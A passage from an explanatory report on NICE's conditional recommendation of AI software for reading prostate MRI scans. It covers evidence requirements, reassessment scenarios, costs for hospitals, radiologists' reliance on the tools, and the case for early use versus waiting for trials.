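The last reason could affect even a company that is working hard to collect evidence. If the company collected data only on scans read with AI, NICE could conclude in January 2028 that more such scans would not show whether the tool reduces biopsies, and withdraw its recommendation a year early. NICE would more likely press the company first to add a comparison with scans read without AI.

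NICE used firmer language for colonoscopy, where the final plan states that it "will withdraw the guidance" if the companies do not meet the monitoring conditions. The draft plan was more flexible about delays. It told companies to contact NICE to arrange an extension if data collection would finish late, although NICE reserved the right to withdraw the guidance instead. The HealthTech manual also tells companies to contact NICE about a delay, but does not guarantee an extension. An extra year for the prostate tools would fall within the manual's normal three-year limit.

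If no evidence arrives, the recommendation does not lapse automatically under the manual's rules on monitoring and reassessment. NICE would have to withdraw it or replace it with new guidance. However, the manual permits core NHS funding "during the evidence generation period" and does not cover what a hospital should do between the end of that period and NICE's next decision.

That gap could be long. NICE typically takes about ten weeks to set the scope of an assessment and 12 to 30 weeks to assess the evidence. If it started only when the two years ended, the committee would meet between about the end of June and the end of October 2029, and final guidance from the new assessment would come later. NICE could shorten the wait by starting on the scope before the period ends, and it says one purpose of monitoring is to help it plan the next assessment. Hospitals would still benefit if the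 final guidance from the current assessment stated whether they can keep using the tools while they wait.

### What NICE could decide

NICE assesses products for routine use after an evidence generation period, according to its *Consultation comments and responses*. "Plausible potential" is no longer enough at that point.

A tool does not have to improve patients' health to pass. NICE applies its usual range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY to products that give slightly less health benefit at a lower cost. Suppose that for every 1,000 scans, a tool saves £25,000 in radiologists' time after paying for the software, but patients lose half a QALY in total because of missed cancers. The NHS saves £50,000 for each QALY lost, and could use that money to gain more health elsewhere. A committee could accept that, though patients and clinicians might find it hard to defend.

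The committee can also limit routine use to certain patients, staff or settings. NICE's conditional recommendation for colonoscopy software similarly excludes people with diagnosed inflammatory bowel disease or Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of bowel cancer. If a prostate MRI tool showed a benefit only in hospitals without a specialist radiologist, NICE could recommend it only for those hospitals.

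Each tool also has to compete with the others. Where possible, the committee compares the products with each other as well as with a radiologist working alone. These invented figures are for 1,000 patients:

| | Extra cost compared with no AI | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | £20,000 | 2.0 | £10,000 |
| Tool B | £32,000 | 2.2 | About £14,500 |

Both tools look like good value compared with no AI. But choosing B over A costs another £12,000 and gains only 0.2 of a QALY, which is £60,000 per QALY. The committee could recommend A alone, even though B is slightly more effective and its maker delivered everything NICE asked for. If the committee cannot tell which tool is better value for money, it can advise hospitals on how to choose, for example by recommending the cheapest.

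If the evidence is still too uncertain, the committee can ask for more research, which ends the tool's access to core NHS funding. The committee rejects a tool only if further evidence is unlikely to show a benefit.

A second conditional period is unlikely. NICE allows one only in exceptional circumstances, and only when the committee recommends none of the products for routine use. If it recommends even one prostate tool for routine use in 2029, the other four cannot have more time under this rule, however close they are to finishing their studies. A company that is running late therefore has a strong reason to arrange an extension before the reassessment starts.

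The software will keep changing after a positive decision. Economists can calculate a switching value, the level of performance at which the decision would change. If a tool is worth its price only when it prevents at least 30 unnecessary biopsies per 1,000 scans, the switching value is 30. A later version that prevented 25 would no longer be worth buying at that price.

### Whether one company's results can help another

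NICE normally judges each tool on its own data, unless the committee has strong reasons to think that evidence from one product shows how well another performs, or NICE is assessing a whole class of products and makes one recommendation for all of them. The class exception is unlikely to apply here because NICE named the seven prostate tools individually and has already reached different decisions on them.

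A positive trial of Prostate Intelligence would therefore do little to help QP-Prostate, even though both mark suspicious areas on the same kind of scan. Their developers trained them separately, and one might miss tumours that the other finds. The case for sharing data is stronger between versions of one product, so DeepHealth could argue that studies of Quantib Prostate apply to DeepHealth Prostate if it can show what changed.

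The rule covers a product's performance, so companies could probably still share information about NHS care. If one study measured how long radiologists take to read a scan without AI, or how often biopsies cause serious infections, economists could use the results in the cost model for all five tools. The companies could save time by agreeing who will collect these figures.

### Where each tool stands

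The table applies these rules to the seven tools. The risks are inferences from what was known about each product and its studies before the two years began.

| Tool | Starting position | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Rad Companion Prostate MR | In NHS use; an American study compares reading with and without it | Good accuracy data but too little on NHS waiting times and workload |
| DeepHealth Prostate | In use through an outside reporting service | NICE decides that studies of older versions do not apply to the current one |
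| ProstatID | No NHS use listed in March 2026 | Little to report at the six-month check |
| Prostate Intelligence (Pi) | NHS pilot at up to 15 hospitals | Plenty of scans but no suitable comparison |
| QP-Prostate | Rollout at seven UK hospitals | Hospitals did not record their results before installing it |
| hProstate | More research needed | No scheduled reassessment |
| mdprostate | More research needed | No scheduled reassessment |

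hProstate and mdprostate could return in two ways. The first is through a change to the draft guidance, and there is an encouraging precedent. The draft colonoscopy guidance conditionally recommended five tools, according to Digital Health's *NICE recommends AI tools that spot bowel cancer warnings earlier*. NICE's final plan lists six, the extra one being CADDIE. A tool left out of a draft list can therefore still appear in the final one.

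mediaire, which makes mdprostate, is better placed to use this route than hevi AI, which makes hProstate. NICE's *Stakeholder list* includes the makers of the other six tools but not hevi AI. Organisations that are not stakeholders can comment on draft guidance through NICE's website, but only stakeholders receive the final draft and can ask NICE to correct factual errors in it.

The second route is to join the reassessment in 2029. When NICE updates guidance, it can widen the scope to include other products, so hevi AI, mediaire and companies with new software could ask it to consider theirs. Until then, they would have to gather evidence without core NHS funding. The committee has to list the uncertainties behind its call for more research, so they would at least know what to study.

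If mdprostate joined late, NICE would assess it for routine use, so it would have to meet the full standard without having had two years of NHS-funded use in which to collect data. NICE looks unlikely to run a new early-use assessment for the two tools, because it generally reserves that approach for topics where evidence is limited for all the products.

NICE will also judge every tool against the care that hospitals provide in 2029. If radiologists working alone have become more accurate by then, or hospitals have found other ways to avoid unnecessary biopsies, a tool that performs as well as it did in 2026 could offer too little improvement to satisfy NICE.

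### Three possible results for one hospital

Suppose a hospital that does 1,000 prostate scans a year signs a three-year contract for one of the five tools in July 2027, at £30,000 a year. NICE publishes its reassessment in December 2029, when the contract has six months left, worth £15,000.

A new decision would not interrupt a patient's care in the way that withdrawing a drug might, because the tool is no longer needed once the radiologist has completed the report. Any biopsy appointment can go ahead. The hospital would mainly have to decide how to handle the next scan and whether to check any old ones.

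#### The tool has good data

Suppose the company's studies show 45 fewer biopsies and seven more significant cancers found per 1,000 people scanned, at an acceptable price. NICE then recommends the tool for routine use. The hospital can keep using it and renew its contract from core funding, and it no longer has to collect data for NICE.

A hospital would not have to renew its contract unless NICE had carried out the reassessment as a technology appraisal, which normally brings a funding requirement. The hospital should also check the terms of the recommendation. Good results for the tool would not be enough to justify a new contract if NICE had limited its use to hospitals without specialist radiologists or had preferred a cheaper competitor.

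#### The tool has too little data

In the second case, the company recruits slowly and can compare only 300 scans read with AI against 300 read without it. Specificity is four percentage points higher with AI, but the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the tool could be lowering specificity by six points or raising it by 14.

NICE would probably ask for more research. The hospital should then stop paying for the tool from core funding, even though nobody has shown that it is ineffective. The hospital would lose the remaining £15,000 unless the company waived it or a research study covered it. It could avoid this loss by asking, before signing, for a clause letting it end the contract if NICE changes the recommendation.

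NICE has sometimes been more lenient towards hospitals that already had a technology. *MRI fusion biopsy systems for diagnosing prostate cancer* found too little evidence to recommend routine adoption of systems that combine MRI images with live ultrasound to guide the biopsy needle. But it allowed centres already using them to continue, and encouraged those centres to collect data or do further research. That guidance was not a reassessment after an early-use period, so hospitals cannot count on similar treatment for the AI tools.

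The hospital would not need to take any special action for patients whose scans it had already read, because a small study with an unclear result gives no particular reason to doubt their reports.

#### The data show no benefit

The third tool's study is much larger, with 3,300 scans in each group. Specificity is the same with and without AI, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. The study also finds no sign that the tool improves sensitivity or saves time.

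Here the uncertainty is small enough to support a decision. Even a three-point gain would prevent only about 20 unnecessary biopsies per 1,000 scans. At the earlier illustrative price of £500 each, that would save about £10,000, while the software costs £30,000. NICE could reasonably conclude that more research would not change the answer and that the NHS should not use the tool. The hospital would have to switch it off and would have a good case for a refund from the company, though its right to one would depend on the contract.

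The hospital would not need to recall patients if the tool had merely failed to help. If the tool had led radiologists to miss more cancers, the company would have to discuss the concern with clinical leads and report it to the medicines and devices regulator and to NICE as appropriate. NICE could also withdraw its recommendation without waiting for the reassessment. The hospital might then decide to re-read the scans of people it had cleared. If it had cleared 400 people a year for two years, re-reading 800 scans at 15 minutes each would take 200 hours. The hospital could re-read them only if it had recorded which scans the tool had processed.

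### What earlier assessments show

NICE has conditionally recommended other AI software, but the closest examples are little guide to how the prostate tools will fare. The consultation on the colonoscopy tools closed in December 2025, so their four-year evidence period cannot end before the end of 2029. The prostate tools started later but could reach the end of their evidence period first.

The radiotherapy and fracture assessments had shorter periods, of three and two years respectively. NICE wrote their evidence generation plans before the companies had collected the data, so the plans show what NICE asked for, but not how many companies delivered the evidence or how many of their products NICE went on to recommend for routine use.

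The fracture assessment is likely to be the most useful comparison once NICE has reassessed those products, because it also covers software that helps people read scans and has the same two-year period. If most of the fracture companies deliver adequate evidence within two years, the timetable for the prostate tools will look realistic. If several need extensions, the makers of the prostate tools would be wise to ask about more time at their first check with NICE.

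## Arguments for and against using the tools before the evidence is complete

By recommending the five tools now, NICE accepts that hospitals may spend two years paying for software that turns out not to help. The argument for taking that risk depends on five claims, each open to challenge: patients urgently need better diagnosis, the tools probably improve it, a radiologist's review limits the harm, using the tools will produce the missing evidence, and NICE can change its mind later.

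Public reactions to the draft have mostly been favourable. Anastasia Chalkidou, NICE's HealthTech programme director, told pharmaphorum that the tools could act as "a second pair of eyes" and help identify scans that need priority review. Amy Rylance of Prostate Cancer UK told Healthcare Today that AI could be a "game changer" for radiologists. She also said men "can get a faster and more accurate diagnosis", which is a stronger claim than the committee's view that the tools have the potential to improve accuracy.

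Prabhakar Rajan was more cautious in his comments to the Science Media Centre, though he did not oppose early use. He wanted researchers to evaluate AI as part of the whole prostate cancer pathway, with radiologists keeping oversight. Rajan declared that he founded and directs the company healthXY and has received payments or educational support from several drug and device companies, including Medtronic and Janssen-Cilag. None of the companies he listed makes any of the seven tools.

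### The need for faster diagnosis

Few people dispute that the NHS diagnoses urological cancers too slowly, but it is harder to say whether software is the right remedy for a shortage of staff. The Royal College of Radiologists has written to the health minister Karin Smyth about hiring freezes in radiology departments and cancer centres (*RCR calls for urgent government intervention on recruitment freezes*). If hospitals are leaving posts empty, filling them could ease some of the pressure.

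Supporters of early use can reply that hospitals could do both. A licence, at the £30,000 a year used in earlier examples, costs far less than a consultant radiologist. But a radiologist still has to read every scan, so the software cannot fill a vacant post. Urgent need is a good reason to try a tool that saves reading time or gets people with cancer to a biopsy sooner, but a weaker reason to buy one for a specialist centre that already reports scans promptly and accurately.

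### Evidence that AI helps radiologists

The best support for the tools comes from a large experiment with a different AI system. In *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* (Twilt, Saha and colleagues, 2025), 61 readers from 17 countries each read 60 prostate scans with AI and without it, with a four-week break between sessions. Sensitivity rose from 94.3% to 96.8% with AI, and specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%. Among 1,000 people with the same rate of cancer as in the study, that would mean finding about eight more significant cancers and wrongly flagging about 22 fewer people. The average number of insignificant cancers diagnosed did not change.

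Sensitivity rose more among less experienced readers (3.7 percentage points) than among experts (1.5), which fits the NICE committee's view that the tools have most potential in places without specialists.

AI support also cut reading time by 21% in a study described in *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology*, a review of published research. If a scan normally takes 15 minutes to read, that saves about three minutes, or just over 50 hours per 1,000 scans.

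*Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* (Ponsiglione, Di Costanzo and colleagues, 2026) found no significant improvement in accuracy when readers used syngo.via MR Prostate AI, commercial software from Siemens Healthineers. The Siemens product that NICE recommended has a different name. Six readers, from trainees to experts, assessed scans from 100 patients, first without AI and then immediately with it. Average sensitivity was 89% without AI and 87% with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Specificity was 73% both times.

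This study was small, with only 26 patients who had significant cancer, so it could easily have missed an improvement as large as the one Twilt and colleagues found. All the readers also worked at a specialist cancer centre, where AI may have less to add. But Twilt and colleagues tested a research system that combined the five best algorithms from an international competition, and a hospital cannot assume that a commercial product will do as well.

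Ponsiglione and colleagues also cite a less encouraging prospective study by Lee and colleagues (2025) of the same Siemens software. With AI, the share of flagged areas that proved to be cancer rose from 48% to 58%, but sensitivity for significant cancer fell from 93% to 80%. Taken together, this research makes it plausible that a good AI system helps radiologists, especially inexperienced ones, but it does not establish that any specific tool among the five does.

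### When the software is wrong

Adrian Hayter of NICE stressed that radiologists would still review every scan. This protects patients only if radiologists notice the software's mistakes.

*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* explains that people who rely too much on software may follow a wrong recommendation, or fail to act because the software gave no warning. With prostate MRI, the first mistake could lead to an unnecessary biopsy, which would at least show that the patient had no cancer. The second could leave a cancer undiscovered for years.

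Some of the most worrying results come from breast imaging. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms while seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made all the suggestions correct for the first 10 mammograms, to build trust, and then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

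| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The overall effect depends on how often the software is wrong. The inexperienced radiologists would rate about 62% of mammograms correctly if 30% of its suggestions were wrong, and about 77% if 5% were wrong. A hospital would hope for an error rate much closer to 5%, although radiologists may also be less alert to mistakes they seldom see.

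Wrong advice can also affect a patient's care after the radiologist has interpreted the scan correctly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainee radiologists sometimes saw a misleading estimate of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly, they changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. The estimates came from a language model, not from image-reading software, but several of the prostate tools also produce risk scores. A radiologist could in principle describe a lesion accurately and then let the score decide whether to suggest a biopsy.

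The prostate results are milder. In the experiment by Ponsiglione and colleagues, readers lowered a suspicious score 15 times after seeing the AI results, and five of those changes involved a patient with significant cancer. They raised a score of 2 eight times, and only one of those patients had significant cancer. These changes were often wrong, but the readers made 600 assessments in total, so AI seldom altered their judgement. Trainees changed their scores 19 times, compared with seven for the experts.

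Radiologists can also trust AI too little. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), eight radiologists assessed 75 prostate scans, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. They did better with the AI than without it, but worse than the AI by itself, because they rejected too much of its correct advice. At least 30 days later, the researchers showed the radiologists how well they and the AI had performed, then gave them the AI's prediction at the start of each new case. The radiologists followed the AI more often, but their accuracy did not improve significantly.

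A radiologist may accept a wrong suggestion from the software on one scan and reject a correct one on the next. More trust in the software would fix only the second problem.

Radiologists' trust in AI also changes with time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists initially rejected 30% of the clots the software flagged, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned when the software was reliable, or they may have stopped checking it as carefully. Either way, a prostate study that covers only the first few months after installation may not describe how radiologists behave at the end of NICE's two-year period.

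Hospitals can reduce the risk of over-reliance on the AI by having radiologists record their own score before they open its results. This takes time, and it works only partly if the software also sorts the queue, because a radiologist who finds a scan at the top of the list already knows that the software rated it as suspicious.

### Loss of skill

Another concern is that radiologists will become worse at reading scans without AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced the software and in 22.4% afterwards.

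The study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the drop. Doctors doing a colonoscopy also have to spot a growth as the camera passes, whereas a radiologist can go back over a scan. Still, the doctors were experienced and the decline appeared within months, so NICE cannot assume that two years is too short for the problem to arise.

The risk to scan-reading skills may be greatest for trainees, who could qualify without having read many prostate scans unaided. A hospital could have them read a share of scans without AI. That would maintain their skills, show whether those skills were declining, and supply some of the comparison data that NICE needs.

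### Whether use will produce the evidence

NICE's approach relies on hospitals learning about the tools by using them. Ordinary use can produce a lot of data. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues analysed more than 100,000 scans, far more than a typical reading experiment could include. The hospital system they studied also introduced the software in stages, which makes comparisons easier.

The results also show why a large number of scans may not be enough. Radiologists sometimes diagnosed a clot when the software had found none. When those patients had another scan within 30 days, the radiologist and the software agreed that 54% of the repeat scans showed no clot. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or the clot may have dissolved with treatment. Prostate researchers would be similarly uncertain about patients who have a clear scan and no biopsy.

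Early use can make the most reliable studies harder to run. A hospital that has bought a tool for all its patients may not want to switch it off for half of them, and radiologists who like it may refuse to take part. Companies also have less reason to gather evidence quickly once they are making sales. NICE can threaten to withdraw its recommendation, and researchers can still compare hospitals that have the tools with hospitals that are waiting for them.

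Other health systems have tried paying for treatments while evidence is collected, and the results have depended heavily on the conditions attached. In the 1990s Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, restricted payment for lung-volume-reduction surgery, an operation for severe emphysema, to patients in a randomised trial. The National Emphysema Treatment Trial enrolled 1,218 patients, and in 2003 its researchers reported that surgery did not improve survival overall but did help patients with a particular pattern of disease. Medicare later developed a wider policy, coverage with evidence development, which also lets it accept data from patient registries.

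The NHS used a looser arrangement for multiple sclerosis drugs in 2002. It paid for the drugs while researchers followed more than 5,000 patients, and companies were supposed to cut their prices if the drugs worked less well than expected. The researchers had no randomised comparison group, and they did not publish the results from the first two years of follow-up until 2009.

Medicare got a clear answer because patients could have the operation only by joining the trial, while the NHS made the drugs widely available and waited years for results that were harder to interpret. NICE's plan for the prostate tools is closer to the NHS scheme, so it is especially important to agree on comparison groups early. Two schemes are too few to show how often companies complete the studies they promise.

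### Reversing the decision

NICE can withdraw a recommendation quickly, but a hospital may find it harder to stop using the software. A short contract or an exit clause limits the financial loss, but it cannot undo changes in how people work.

Suppose a hospital expects the tool to save time and decides not to replace a radiologist who retires. If NICE withdraws its support a year later, the hospital has to find another radiologist during a shortage, while the remaining staff read scans without software they have come to depend on. A department that uses AI to order its queue would also have to go back to reading scans in the order they arrive, or find another way to identify the urgent ones.

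Some harms to patients are permanent. If the software leads a radiologist to find a harmless cancer and the patient has surgery with lasting side effects, withdrawing the recommendation in 2029 will not undo them. Nor will it reverse the spread of a dangerous cancer after a wrong all-clear.

Refusing to recommend the tools would not have removed these risks, because NICE found that hospitals were already using three of them in March 2026. A fixed period with a planned reassessment gives those hospitals a deadline to justify the spending. This makes it easier to stop using the software than if they had bought it with no end date, though never buying it would be easier still.

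### Waiting for trials or limiting use to them

NICE could have asked the NHS to wait until trials had finished. According to MedImaging, the researchers running PARADIGM consider rigorous trials essential before routine adoption. Their view is compatible with NICE's position, since NICE has delayed its own decision on routine use, but it raises the question of why hospitals should start using the tools before the trials finish.

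NICE could instead have restricted core NHS funding for the tools to their use in research, or asked for more research on all seven, as it did with hProstate and mdprostate. Patients could then have had their scans read with AI mainly at hospitals taking part in studies.

An illustrative calculation shows the harm each choice could do. Suppose hospitals interested in the tools scan 10,000 people over two years, and 34% have significant cancer, as in the study by Twilt and colleagues. If NICE allowed use only in trials, 2,000 people would take part and half of them would have their scans read with AI. The table shows what would happen if the tools raised sensitivity by 2.5 percentage points, as Twilt and colleagues found, or lowered it by two points, a difference that Ponsiglione and colleagues observed but could not distinguish from chance.

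| Policy | Scans read with AI | If sensitivity rises by 2.5 points | If sensitivity falls by 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early use | 10,000 | 85 more significant cancers found | 68 more missed |
| Use only in trials | 1,000 | 8 or 9 more found | About 7 more missed |
| Waiting | None | None | None |

If the tools work as well as the system that Twilt and colleagues tested, waiting means missing cancer in 85 people when AI could have helped to find it. If the tools make radiologists slightly worse, early use harms almost as many. Not all of these people would suffer lasting damage, because some significant cancers grow slowly and doctors would find many of them through further PSA tests. Changes in the number of unnecessary biopsies would also matter. But on these figures, early use is reasonable only if the tools are more likely to help than to harm, and hospitals need to be able to detect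 harm quickly.

Waiting for complete evidence protects patients from a bad tool, but it relies on someone else to run the trials. PARADIGM and the American study of AI-Rad Companion Prostate MR could go ahead without a NICE recommendation. ProstatID had no listed NHS use, and its maker might struggle to fund a British trial without the prospect of sales. The NHS could wait several years and still lack evidence on some of the tools.

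Restricting the tools to trials would produce the most reliable evidence and expose fewer people to a bad tool. The main disadvantage is that patients at smaller hospitals, where AI may help most, would be the least likely to have access to it, because large teaching hospitals tend to do the most research, and they usually have specialist radiologists already. Researchers could avoid this problem by recruiting smaller hospitals and paying for the extra staff time.

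Early use becomes more like a trial if hospitals adopt the tools in random order, as in a stepped-wedge trial. NICE's rules do not require this, so the companies and hospitals would have to agree to it before installation.

Patients would still have less protection than in most trials, where participants usually give consent and an independent committee can stop the study if it sees signs of harm. A patient who has a routine scan at a hospital using one of the five tools may not know that the evidence for the tool is incomplete. The hospital should tell patients that it is using AI, and it should make someone responsible for reviewing missed cancers during the two years rather than wait for the company's final results.
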